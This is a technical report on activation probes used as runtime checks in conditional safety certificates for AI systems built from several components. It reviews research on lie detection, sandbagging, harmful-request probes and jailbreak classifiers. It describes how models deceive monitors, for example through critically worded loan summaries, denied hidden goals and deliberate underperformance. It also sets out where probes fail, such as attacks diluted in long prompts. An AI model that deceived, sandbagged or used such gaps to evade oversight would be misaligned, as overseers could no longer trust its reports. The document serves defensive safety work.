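# Internal-activation probes as runtime checks for deception and harmful intent in composed AI systems

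## Conditional safety certificates and activation probes

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is a machine-readable certificate whose guarantees hold only while runtime checks confirm its stated conditions. Engineers developed ConSerts for machines from different manufacturers that connect to each other in the field, such as a tractor and the implement it pulls. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes internally and outputs a score for some property, such as whether a language model is stating something it believes to be false.

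ConSerts are relevant to probes because companies now assemble AI systems much as farmers combine machines. A travel service might connect one company's language model to a second company's payment agent and a third company's search tool at the moment a customer asks for a flight. A *component* is any model, agent or service joined with others in this way. Its *provider* runs or supplies it, and the *integrator* builds the system that uses it. The integrator wants some assurance that another company's model is not lying, holding back effort or working towards a harmful end. ConSerts allow checks during operation, and a probe might serve as one.

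### Why certification has to continue at run time

Conventional certification happens before use. Safety experts work out what could go wrong and check that the design prevents it, which they can only do if they know what the system consists of. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) point out in *WAP*, which first appeared in 2015, that machines which link up temporarily can form an unknown and potentially infinite number of configurations. In farming, tractors, implements, display terminals and GPS units come from many manufacturers, and nobody can analyse every combination beforehand. The products on sale when they wrote avoided this problem by working only in fixed pairs of tractor and implement that the manufacturers had analysed together.

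In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) note that traditional safety methods rely on a complete understanding of a system and its environment. To avoid this requirement, they describe moving part of the certification into operation, when the facts about the current configuration are available. The computer scientist John Rushby proposed similar "just-in-time" certification in 2007, and ConSerts follow the same idea.

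*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) argues that certifying each part separately is not enough, because safety is a property of the whole system in its context and a combination of safe systems is not automatically safe. The maker of one part cannot see the whole system. The paper proposes that one system direct the others for as long as they cooperate. That system sits at the root of a temporary hierarchy and takes responsibility for the safety of the whole.

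### How a ConSert works

ConSerts are a first, partial version of what Schneider, Trapp and colleagues call a digital dependability identity, a model of everything relevant to how far others can depend on a component. The component's maker maintains this model over the component's whole life. A ConSert covers only safety. As with an ordinary certificate, safety experts or an authorised body issue it at development time, after checking the safety argument by hand. But where the argument depends on something outside the component, which nobody can verify yet, they write a condition into the certificate for the running system to evaluate.

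A ConSert is a set of Boolean functions, one for each level of guarantee of each service that a component offers. Each function takes demands and runtime evidence as inputs and outputs whether the guarantee holds. A *guarantee* is a safety property that the component provides, and a *demand* is a property that it needs from the components around it. *Runtime evidence* is a check made during operation that returns true or false.

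The example in the 2015 paper is a farmer who couples a round baler to a tractor and mounts a scanner on the front to measure the row of cut crop ahead. The baler takes control of the tractor, steers it along the row, stops it when the bale reaches the right size, ejects the bale and waits for the operator to restart the process. One hazard is that the tractor accelerates by itself during the stop, when somebody may be standing nearby.

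ISO 25119, the safety standard for agricultural machinery, grades such a hazard by its severity, how well people could control it and how often they are exposed to it. Schneider and colleagues assume a life-threatening hazard that nobody can control. Near housing, they put bystanders' exposure at 1 to 10% of operating time, which requires an integrity level of AgPL (agricultural performance level) d. Elsewhere, they put it at 0.1 to 1%, and the less demanding AgPL c is sufficient.

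The baler's ConSert therefore offers three levels of guarantee. The highest includes AgPL d against self-acceleration at standstill and allows full automation. The middle level allows full automation only in specific areas. The default guarantee, which the baler can always give, allows very little: no automated steering, for instance, and no acceleration from standstill. A simplified rendering of the three functions (not the paper's own notation) would be:

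g₁ = T_d ∧ S

g₂ = T_c ∧ S ∧ R

g₃ = true

T_d is the demand that the tractor guarantees freedom from self-acceleration at AgPL d, and T_c is the same demand at AgPL c. S is a demand on the scanner. R is runtime evidence that is true when comparing the GPS position with an annotated map shows that the machines are away from housing. Suppose the tractor can offer only AgPL c. In a remote field, g₁ is false and g₂ is true, so the baler may run fully automated. If the farmer moves to a field beside a playground, R becomes false and only the default guarantee remains. The baler loses most of its automation, but the farmer can still use it.

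When the operator starts the application, the evaluation begins with the leaf systems, which depend on no other system's services. They determine their own runtime evidence and pass the results up the hierarchy. Each system above them compares its demands with the guarantees from below and determines what it can guarantee in turn. At the top, the baling application determines the guarantee for the whole combination. Each manufacturer has to analyse only the direct dependencies of its own machine.

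### What may serve as runtime evidence

In the paper, runtime evidence can in principle come from any analysis that runs during operation and gives a Boolean result. One example is a sensor that measures the surrounding temperature where temperature affects safety. The paper adds that a mechanism such as the GPS and map check must itself be safe, and assumes in its example that it is. If a probe replaces the GPS check, the difficulty lies in justifying that assumption.

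They also distinguish evidence that stays inside one device from evidence that needs information from other devices. A manufacturer can design internal evidence more or less as it likes. A check that needs information from somebody else's machine requires a standard, or at least a guideline for the whole field, because the parties have to agree on what the information means and how to exchange it. The distinction also applies to AI components. A provider that runs a probe on its own model and uses the result to decide which guarantee to offer is using internal evidence. An integrator that wants the probe's verdict itself, from a model on another company's servers, needs a common definition of that verdict.

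A Boolean value also leaves out the reasons for believing it. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) therefore argue in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* that guarantees exchanged at run time are not enough. They want systems to be able to inspect each other's assurance cases, the structured arguments that connect a safety claim to its evidence. They do not ask machines to redo the hazard analysis or the verification during operation, since that work takes human judgement. A probe's assurance case would have to cover how its developers trained it, which examples they tested it on and how often it was wrong.

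### What a probe reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long vector of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are the model's *activations*, and they never appear in the reply.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) gives the usual definition of probing, which is training a classifier on a network's hidden states (also called activations) to identify specific properties of the input. Researchers collect transcripts they can label, such as honest and dishonest answers, and run the model over them. They save the activations and fit a classifier that separates the two groups, without changing the model. The simplest version is a linear probe, which scores a weighted sum of the activations. More elaborate probes combine many layers and tokens. Both kinds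 produce a single number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm.

A probe is a white-box method because it needs access to the model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most common is a text monitor, a second language model that reads and judges the transcript. A text monitor that also reads the model's written reasoning is called a chain-of-thought monitor. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes another black-box method, a detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and classifies the model's answers.

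The best argument for checking a model's activations comes from an experiment in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). It used two *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a hidden behaviour so that they can test detectors on them. Both models denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the lies and raised a false alarm on 3% of the honest denials. Its training data consisted of a different kind of falsehood, statements that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation, so it cannot have memorised this particular case. However, researchers had trained the hidden goal into the model, and a goal that arises by itself might affect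 the activations differently.

### Three numbers for judging a detector

The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good cases that do. Suppose a probe scores four lies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, three of the four lies raise an alarm, so the detection rate is 75%. One of the five honest answers also raises an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

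The third number, *AUROC*, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nine answers form twenty pairs of one lie and one honest answer. The lie scores higher in seventeen of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

A certificate requires a verdict, and therefore a threshold. AUROC, which researchers like because it summarizes a detector in one number, can be high even when the detector performs poorly at the threshold an integrator can tolerate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured several detectors of harmful requests at the threshold where 1% of harmless requests raise an alarm. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught about 80% of the harmful requests. A safety classifier already in deployment had an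 AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%.

### Four things a probe might be looking for

Research on this subject uses terms loosely. *Truth is Universal* (2024) treats lying and deceiving as one thing, knowingly outputting false statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a test of eight earlier probes, found that developers had presented some of them as deception probes although they were in effect trained to detect lies. This may do little harm in a research paper, but an integrator relies on the wording of a certificate, and a probe could have at least four different targets.

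Below, a *lie*, or *knowing falsehood*, is a statement the model makes while believing it to be false, even if the statement happens to be true. Honest mistakes are not lies. Identifying a lie therefore requires evidence of what the model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds. The conversation may contain the fact, as when a tool returns a result that the model then misreports. The model may answer differently once the experimenter removes the pressure to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

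Even so, it can be hard to determine what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini model in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

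*Deception by true but misleading statements* falls outside that definition. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This can be done without any false statements. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, and the monitor did not penalise this. Every line of such a summary can be true, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

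It is also unclear whether that model was deceiving anyone strategically, since it may have picked up a habit of phrasing without any plan to deceive. Role-play raises a similar doubt. When a test prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it lied as the script required, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture, so it may have been writing fiction. Because intent is hard to establish, Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude deceptive intent and misleading truths from what they try to detect. Smith and colleagues think this narrower aim is promising, because follow-up questions may turn a model's hidden deception into an outright false answer. However, they expect a falsehood detector to miss more cases and to face much the same problems with belief and role-play.

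*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a task or test. Smith and colleagues count it as strategic deception when the model reasons that a poor result will get it deployed. A sandbagging model may lie by giving answers it believes are wrong, but it may also write mediocre code without making any claim about it. Deception probes have an uneven record of detecting sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on a sandbagging model named Cedar. On another, named Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had received the password that restored its full performance. At tic-tac-toe, however, even Cedar's scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose.

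*Harmful intent* may belong to the sender or to the model. Llorente-Saguer's probes detect harmful requests, which are inputs that seek help with serious harm and so reflect the sender's intent. The probes work about equally well on models whose tendency to refuse has been removed, so an alarm doesn't indicate whether the model will comply. Hollinsworth and colleagues approached the model's own intent indirectly, using agents that had secret instructions to pursue a side task. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answer "No", and used the probe to test whether that answer was a lie. The score was the difference between the probe's readings for "No" and for "Yes". This method turns a question about intent into one about falsehood, but it depends on the model representing its own action as something the user did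 not ask for.

### Conditions that software can test exactly

Integrators can check much of what they want to know without a classifier. A program can confirm that the right software version is running by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and comparing it with the expected value. It can also look up whether an agent has permission to use a payment tool, or block every network address that is not on a list. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sorts such conditions for AI agents into five classes: data leaks, budgets, forbidden tools and destinations, consistency with the task's state, and log integrity. Each condition is decidable, which means that a program can always determine whether it holds.

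Exact tests can also cover sequences of actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its conduct, both written in temporal logic. For example, a contract might require an agent to authenticate before it transfers money. Such guarantees can also be combined, much as in a ConSert. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) derives a module's guarantees from those of its parts and records which proofs depend on which conditions. If a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can use this record to trace the affected contracts.

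However, these tests show only what an agent did or could have done, not whether it reported honestly or made a sincere effort. An agent can stay within all its permissions and still tell the integrator that a failed test passed.

A certificate that relies on a probe would state that the model is not lying, but the check establishes only that a score is below a threshold. With an exact test, such as whether a permission is on a list, the condition and the check are practically the same. ConSerts accept thermometers, which have the same weakness as probes, but engineers can calibrate a thermometer against a better instrument. No reference instrument exists for what a language model believes, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough reliably labelled examples of strategic deception. A probe is also a machine-learning component, and Schneider, Reich and colleagues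 hold that nobody can yet produce strong evidence that such a component will always work as intended. They advise engineers to make simpler redundant mechanisms responsible for safety instead.

A probe can also learn a close proxy for its target and fail only where the two differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested models that had to tell the truth to an ally and its opposite to a rival. A probe fitted only on the conversations with allies could not distinguish the true answer from the answer the task prescribed, because the two were always the same there. On tests outside its training domain, its average AUROC over four models fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation could recover the true answer perfectly, so the information was still present in the activations.

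If a probe used as evidence in a ConSert wrongly returns false, the system drops to a lower guarantee and does less than it safely could, whereas if it wrongly returns true, the system gives a guarantee that does not hold, and every component further up the hierarchy relies on it. A thresholded probe returns true or false during operation, which is the form runtime evidence requires. That does not establish that the result is reliable enough to support a safety guarantee.

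## How a probe reaches a verdict, with harmful requests as the example

Probes that detect harmful requests have the most complete public record, including formulas, test results and running costs, so they are the easiest example for following a probe from its training data to an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting prompts that ask the Gemini 2.5 Flash model for help with cyberattacks.

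Harmful cybersecurity requests are a hard test case because a request to exploit a software flaw looks much like a request to fix one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. A detector that reacts to the topic alone would block security staff and students along with attackers.

### From labelled prompts to an alarm

Building a probe starts with prompts labelled harmful (1) or harmless (0). In the Gemini study, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts. Many of the harmless prompts came from real use of Google's products, after the company removed personal information.

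Next, the developers choose a layer of the language model. Kramár and colleagues used one halfway through. At the chosen layer, a prompt S with n tokens gives n activation vectors, x₁ to xₙ, each a list of d numbers.

The probe reduces all these vectors to a single number, f(S). A standard function, the sigmoid σ, converts this number into a value p between 0 and 1:

p = σ(f(S) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

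The constant b is one of the values the probe learns. Training adjusts the probe so that p comes close to the label ℓ on as many prompts as possible, by minimising a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

The loss is close to zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label. After training, the probe raises an alarm whenever p exceeds the chosen threshold τ.

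An integrator should not read p as the probability that a prompt is harmful, even though it looks like one. Attacks make up well over half of the training prompts that Kramár and colleagues list but are very rare in real traffic, so the same value of p corresponds to a different chance of harm in each setting.

### Four ways to combine the tokens

A prompt may be a few words long or a million tokens, and the probe has to turn either into one number. The simplest design is the mean-pooled linear probe:

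f(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here w is a list of d learned weights, and w·xⱼ is the weighted sum of the numbers for token j. The probe gives each token a score and averages the scores.

An exponential moving average (EMA) probe trains in the same way but combines the scores differently once it is in use. Kramár and colleagues credit the idea to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic. The probe goes through the text in order and keeps a running score e:

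eⱼ = α(w·xⱼ) + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁, with e₀ = 0

f(S) = maxⱼ eⱼ

With α = 0.5, the value used in the Gemini study, the newest token gets half the weight in the running score, the token before it gets a quarter, and so on. The probe outputs the highest value the running score reaches.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It first passes each xⱼ through a small neural network, which produces a new vector yⱼ. The probe has H parts called heads, and each head h has two learned vectors. The query qₕ determines how much weight a token receives, and the value vₕ determines its score:

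f(S) = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

This is a weighted average, and updating it as text arrives takes little compute. For each head, the program keeps running sums for the numerator and denominator and adds one term to each for every new token, so it never has to go back over the earlier text.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights. Each head takes the single highest score anywhere in the text:

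f(S) = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

To see why the choice matters, suppose harmful tokens score 6, all others score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0. The attention probe has one head and gives each token that scores 6 twenty times the weight of a token that scores −1. In every row of the table except the last, the harmful passage is the same ten tokens and only the length of the text around it changes. In the last row the text is harmless, but one token happens to score 6. The table also includes a rolling mean, which averages the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

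| Text | Mean | Attention | EMA | Rolling mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, harmful passage | 2.50 | 5.67 | 5.99 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1,000 tokens, harmful passage | −0.93 | 0.18 | 5.99 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1,000,000 tokens, harmful passage | −1.00 | −1.00 | 5.99 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1,000 tokens, harmless, one stray token | −0.99 | −0.86 | 2.50 | −0.30 | 6.00 |

Averaging detects the passage in the short text but misses it among 1,000 tokens. Attention detects it among 1,000 tokens but not among a million, because even a weight of twenty is negligible against a million ordinary tokens. Taking the maximum detects the passage at any length, but it also flags the stray token.

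That weakness grows with the length of the text, because every extra token is another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 59% of the time.

For most of their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues used a probe that slides a ten-token window along the text, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest result. This compromise gives an isolated token less influence than a plain maximum would, and it prevents a long text from diluting a harmful passage. The attention weights do make the probe somewhat more sensitive to stray tokens than a plain rolling mean would be.

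### What happened on long prompts

The training mixture that Kramár and colleagues list for their probes has 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. Their nine test sets shared no prompts with the training data and contained different kinds of data. For example, the ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts came from another.

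Two of the test sets contained very long prompts, which were absent from the training data. The researchers made these prompts by combining short coding questions or attack requests with entire software repositories. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful versions, the request appeared at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. Removing requests that overlapped with the training data left 436 of the original 2,147 long attacks for evaluation.

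The probes were compared with three Gemini models that received the same prompts as text and instructions for spotting cyber misuse. The overall error in the last column is a weighted average over all nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
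|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| EMA probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected rolling probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The results follow the pattern of the toy example. The mean-pooled probe missed almost every long attack, though it missed only 14% of the short ones. The attention probe also failed on long attacks. It raised no alarms on long harmless prompts, although Kramár and colleagues at one point describe its fault as raising too many. The probes that use a maximum caught nearly all the attacks but also raised false alarms. One MultiMax variant with twenty heads raised an alarm on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

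An integrator who looked only at the overall error would miss the attention probe's failure. At 3.53%, the probe's overall error is lower than Flash Lite's, partly because the weighting favours a detector that rarely flags anything. Long contexts are normal in composed systems, since an agent accumulates search results, files and messages from other components as it works. A probe validated on short prompts might give almost no protection in those contexts.

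Training on long prompts also solves the problem. An attention probe trained on them missed only 1.3% of the long attacks and had an overall error of 2.38%. However, this increased the cost of training 22-fold, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The rolling probe performed almost as well after training on short prompts alone.

A plain attention probe is good enough when the training and test data are alike. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets for tasks such as classifying news and judging ethical statements, using the open model Gemma 2 9B. The attention probe was among the best, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. The same design misses seven in eight attacks in long prompts, a failure that could not have been predicted from this result.

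A probe's training starts from random values, so its performance depends partly on chance. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the probe with the lowest error on separate validation data. This usually helped only a little, far less than switching to a better design. But some MultiMax versions varied widely from one run to the next, so a certificate would have to identify the exact trained probe, not just its design and training method.

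### Probes compared with language models

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had overall errors of 2.04% and 2.21%, both lower than the selected probe's 2.64%. The paper claims in one place that a variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but that variant's error in the results table is 2.50%. The confidence intervals are wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

The differences between the probe and Flash were larger on some kinds of input than they were overall, and they went in both directions. Each missed 8.6% of short attacks. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that superficially resemble attacks, while Flash wrongly flagged 14.1%. But the probe missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation, and Flash missed 14%. This may be partly because the training data contained only 41 examples of such conversations.

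Testing a probe on harmless prompts that resemble attacks shows whether it detects harm or only a topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines this with pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, and notes that decoding a property from activations does not establish robust detection. A false-alarm rate of 6.7% on harmless prompts that resemble attacks would be a serious nuisance to a security company, even if the rate on general traffic is below 1%.

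The probe's main advantage is that it needs little extra compute. A second language model used as a monitor has to process the whole prompt again, which can double the compute for a request if the monitor is as capable as the model it watches. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues put the compute it needs at less than 1/10,000 of a language model's.

### Consulting a larger model only in doubtful cases

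A *cascade* combines a detector that needs little compute with one that needs more. The Gemini study's version has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt passes. If it is at or above τ₂, the probe raises an alarm by itself. A language model classifies the prompt only if the score lies between the two thresholds.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars again overlap. The cascade can outperform both because they make different mistakes, and the probe is sometimes confidently right where Flash is wrong. Kramár and colleagues report that this setting consults Flash on 8% of inputs, although an appendix gives about 3%, and that it costs roughly 1/50 as much as running Flash on everything. They do not reconcile these figures. If 8% is correct, the prompts that reached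 Flash must have been much shorter than average for the cost to be that low.

A cascade cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. A harmful prompt that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model. If a mean-pooled probe gave a long attack the same low score as harmless text, even the best available language model would not catch it as a second stage.

A certificate for a cascade would have to describe the probe, the two thresholds, the language model and the instructions for that model. An update to any of them could change the verdict.

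### Anthropic's probe on all layers

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also begins with a probe. It was built to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a model to give harmful information despite its safety training, in this case information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Whereas the Gemini probes judge only the prompt, this system judges the prompt and the reply together while the model is still writing, because a coded reply may look innocent unless it is read with the question.

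Judging an unfinished reply creates a problem in training. The label applies to the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared beginning, because one of the two exchanges is labelled harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They average the score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm. Writing z̄ₜ for this averaged score at token t, they also weight the loss at each token by

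exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where the sum runs over all the positions s that the loss covers. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the harmless beginning as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a correspondingly large penalty. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, since it requires the program to remember only one number. Each change improved the probe on its own, and the two together worked best.

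Cunningham and colleagues also differ from the Gemini work in using every layer of the model. For each token, they join the vectors from all layers into one list and fit a linear probe to it. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the list has 188,416 numbers. Applying the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. Using fewer layers always gave a worse result. With all layers, and a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of a set of recorded jailbreaks.

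Kramár and colleagues did not test probes on all layers, so it is unknown whether this would have helped with their long prompts. To detect lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more flexible probe that applies attention across both layers and token positions. They chose this design because earlier work suggested that models may represent different forms of deception differently, in which case a single weighted sum could miss some of them.

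In Anthropic's complete system, the probe reads every exchange. When its score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, made by further training the small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, reads the text. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Unlike the Gemini cascade, this one never refuses anything on the probe's score alone. The probe can raise many false alarms without much harm, because most of them only trigger a second check. Pairing the probe with a text classifier also worked better than pairing two text classifiers, apparently because the probe and a text classifier had fewer errors in common.

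Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the share of harmless requests refused may be lower. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single text classifier on everything. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

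Hired testers submitted about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, though other attackers may be more skilled or persistent. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that ordinary software bugs could let attackers bypass the classifiers. A certificate that covered only the probe's accuracy would not cover such bugs.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes in production. Google DeepMind reports that its findings informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic reports that its system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also have a two-stage design, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage as a lightweight topic filter and do not mention activations.

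Outsiders can check little of this. *When benchmarks lie*, which tests detectors of malicious prompts on 18 public datasets, criticizes earlier work on probes for relying on proprietary data or a single dataset. That criticism applies to both companies' main results. An integrator who wanted to rely on one of these probes would have to trust the provider's error rates or run new tests.

### Screening messages from another component

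The Gemini probes classify incoming requests, and Anthropic's probe classifies exchanges by whether they contain harmful content. Neither measures whether the probed model is honest.

In a composed system, a request often comes from another component. If a compromised search tool asked the travel service's model to attack the airline's website, a probe on that model could raise an alarm before the model acted. The probe could therefore supply internal runtime evidence for a narrow guarantee, for example that the model will not process messages the probe flags as cyber misuse.

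However, the probe would read the activations of the model that receives the message, not those of the component that sent it. If the payment agent falsely reports that a payment went through, the message contains nothing harmful, and the receiving model may have no information that contradicts it. In that case, the receiving model's activations cannot reveal the lie, and somebody would have to examine the payment agent itself to detect it.

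The receiving model's inputs could also pass every check, and the model could still lie to the customer about the price. A low score from a request probe would be correct, since the customer's request was harmless. A probe has to examine the model's own statements to support a guarantee about honesty.

### Asking the model whether it lied

One way to do this is for the operator to follow the model's answer with a yes-or-no question such as "Did you lie?" The reply alone is not much use, because a model that has lied will often lie again. *How to Catch an AI Liar* put 14 such questions, including "Are you sure about that?", to models that had just lied, and the models frequently stood by the lie. The follow-up method therefore ignores whether the model says yes or no and applies a probe to the activations at that token.

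Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes an early probe that required almost no training data. The researchers tested it on model organisms, which were models deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. They built the probe from generic questions with opposite answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other gives a direction, and the probe measures how far new activations point along it. Building it did not require knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour.

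In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute train a probe specifically for this purpose. Earlier researchers had mostly applied a probe trained on ordinary text to a follow-up question. This paper includes the question in the training transcripts, so that the probe learns from the same situation in which it will be used. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the probe is a logistic regression, a linear probe of the kind described above, on the activations at the yes-or-no token. If the answer takes up several tokens, the activations are averaged across them.

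This avoids dilution, since the probe reads the same short answer whether the conversation before it was ten tokens long or a million. The method rests on the hypothesis that a lie may stand out more clearly in the activations when the model has to assess what it has just said. The model might still lose track of one false statement in a very long conversation. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, the probe's accuracy dropped sharply on models trained to lie, though less than that of an earlier deception probe.

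In another variant, the operator also supplies the answer, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when they questioned their agents. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" before applying the probe. On Meta's Llama models, this greatly improved detection on one dataset, helped slightly on another and made no difference on a third. On Alibaba's Qwen models, it made detection somewhat worse. Results for a follow-up question on one model family are therefore weak evidence about another.

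The method requires more of the operator than screening requests does. The operator has to copy the conversation at the point of interest and ask the question in the copy, so that the question and answer do not influence the model's later work. The model then has to process the question and either generate an answer or process one the operator has written. This takes only a few extra tokens if the model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory. Otherwise, the model has to process the whole conversation again. The operator must also read the activations at exactly the right token and in the layer on which the probe was trained.

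An integrator who runs an open model on its own computers can do all of this. One who uses the model only through a text interface can send the question and receive the answer, but cannot read the activations, which stay with the provider.

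## Thresholds and false alarms over a whole task

When an operator asks a model "Did you lie?" after every step of a task, each probe reading can raise a false alarm. A probe that rarely errs on single answers may therefore interrupt most honest tasks. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) examines what must be true before an operator can act on a probe's scores, and audits probes on four datasets.

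The paper has a single author, at Alibaba Cloud, and the monitored models it names have only 3 and 7 billion parameters. Gao's probes target high-stakes requests, upcoming refusals, agents that obey planted instructions, and tasks that will fail. None of the datasets tests for lies or sandbagging, so the detection rates are weak evidence about lie detectors. The statistics, which Gao takes largely from earlier work, apply to any probe with a threshold.

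### How a high AUROC can go with no detections

AUROC weights every pair of a bad and a good case equally, but an integrator who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of good cases needs to know what fraction of bad cases score higher than 95% of the good ones.

Suppose an integrator tests probe A on 100 honest tasks and some deceptive ones. Six honest tasks score higher than every deceptive task, and the other 94 score lower than every deceptive task. A random deceptive task outscores a random honest one 94% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.94. But the integrator can accept only five false alarms, so the threshold must be at least the sixth-highest honest score. No deceptive task scores above that threshold, so probe A detects none of them.

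Probe B scores half of the deceptive tasks higher than any honest task and scores the other half no differently from honest tasks. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it can detect half of the deceptive tasks with no false alarms.

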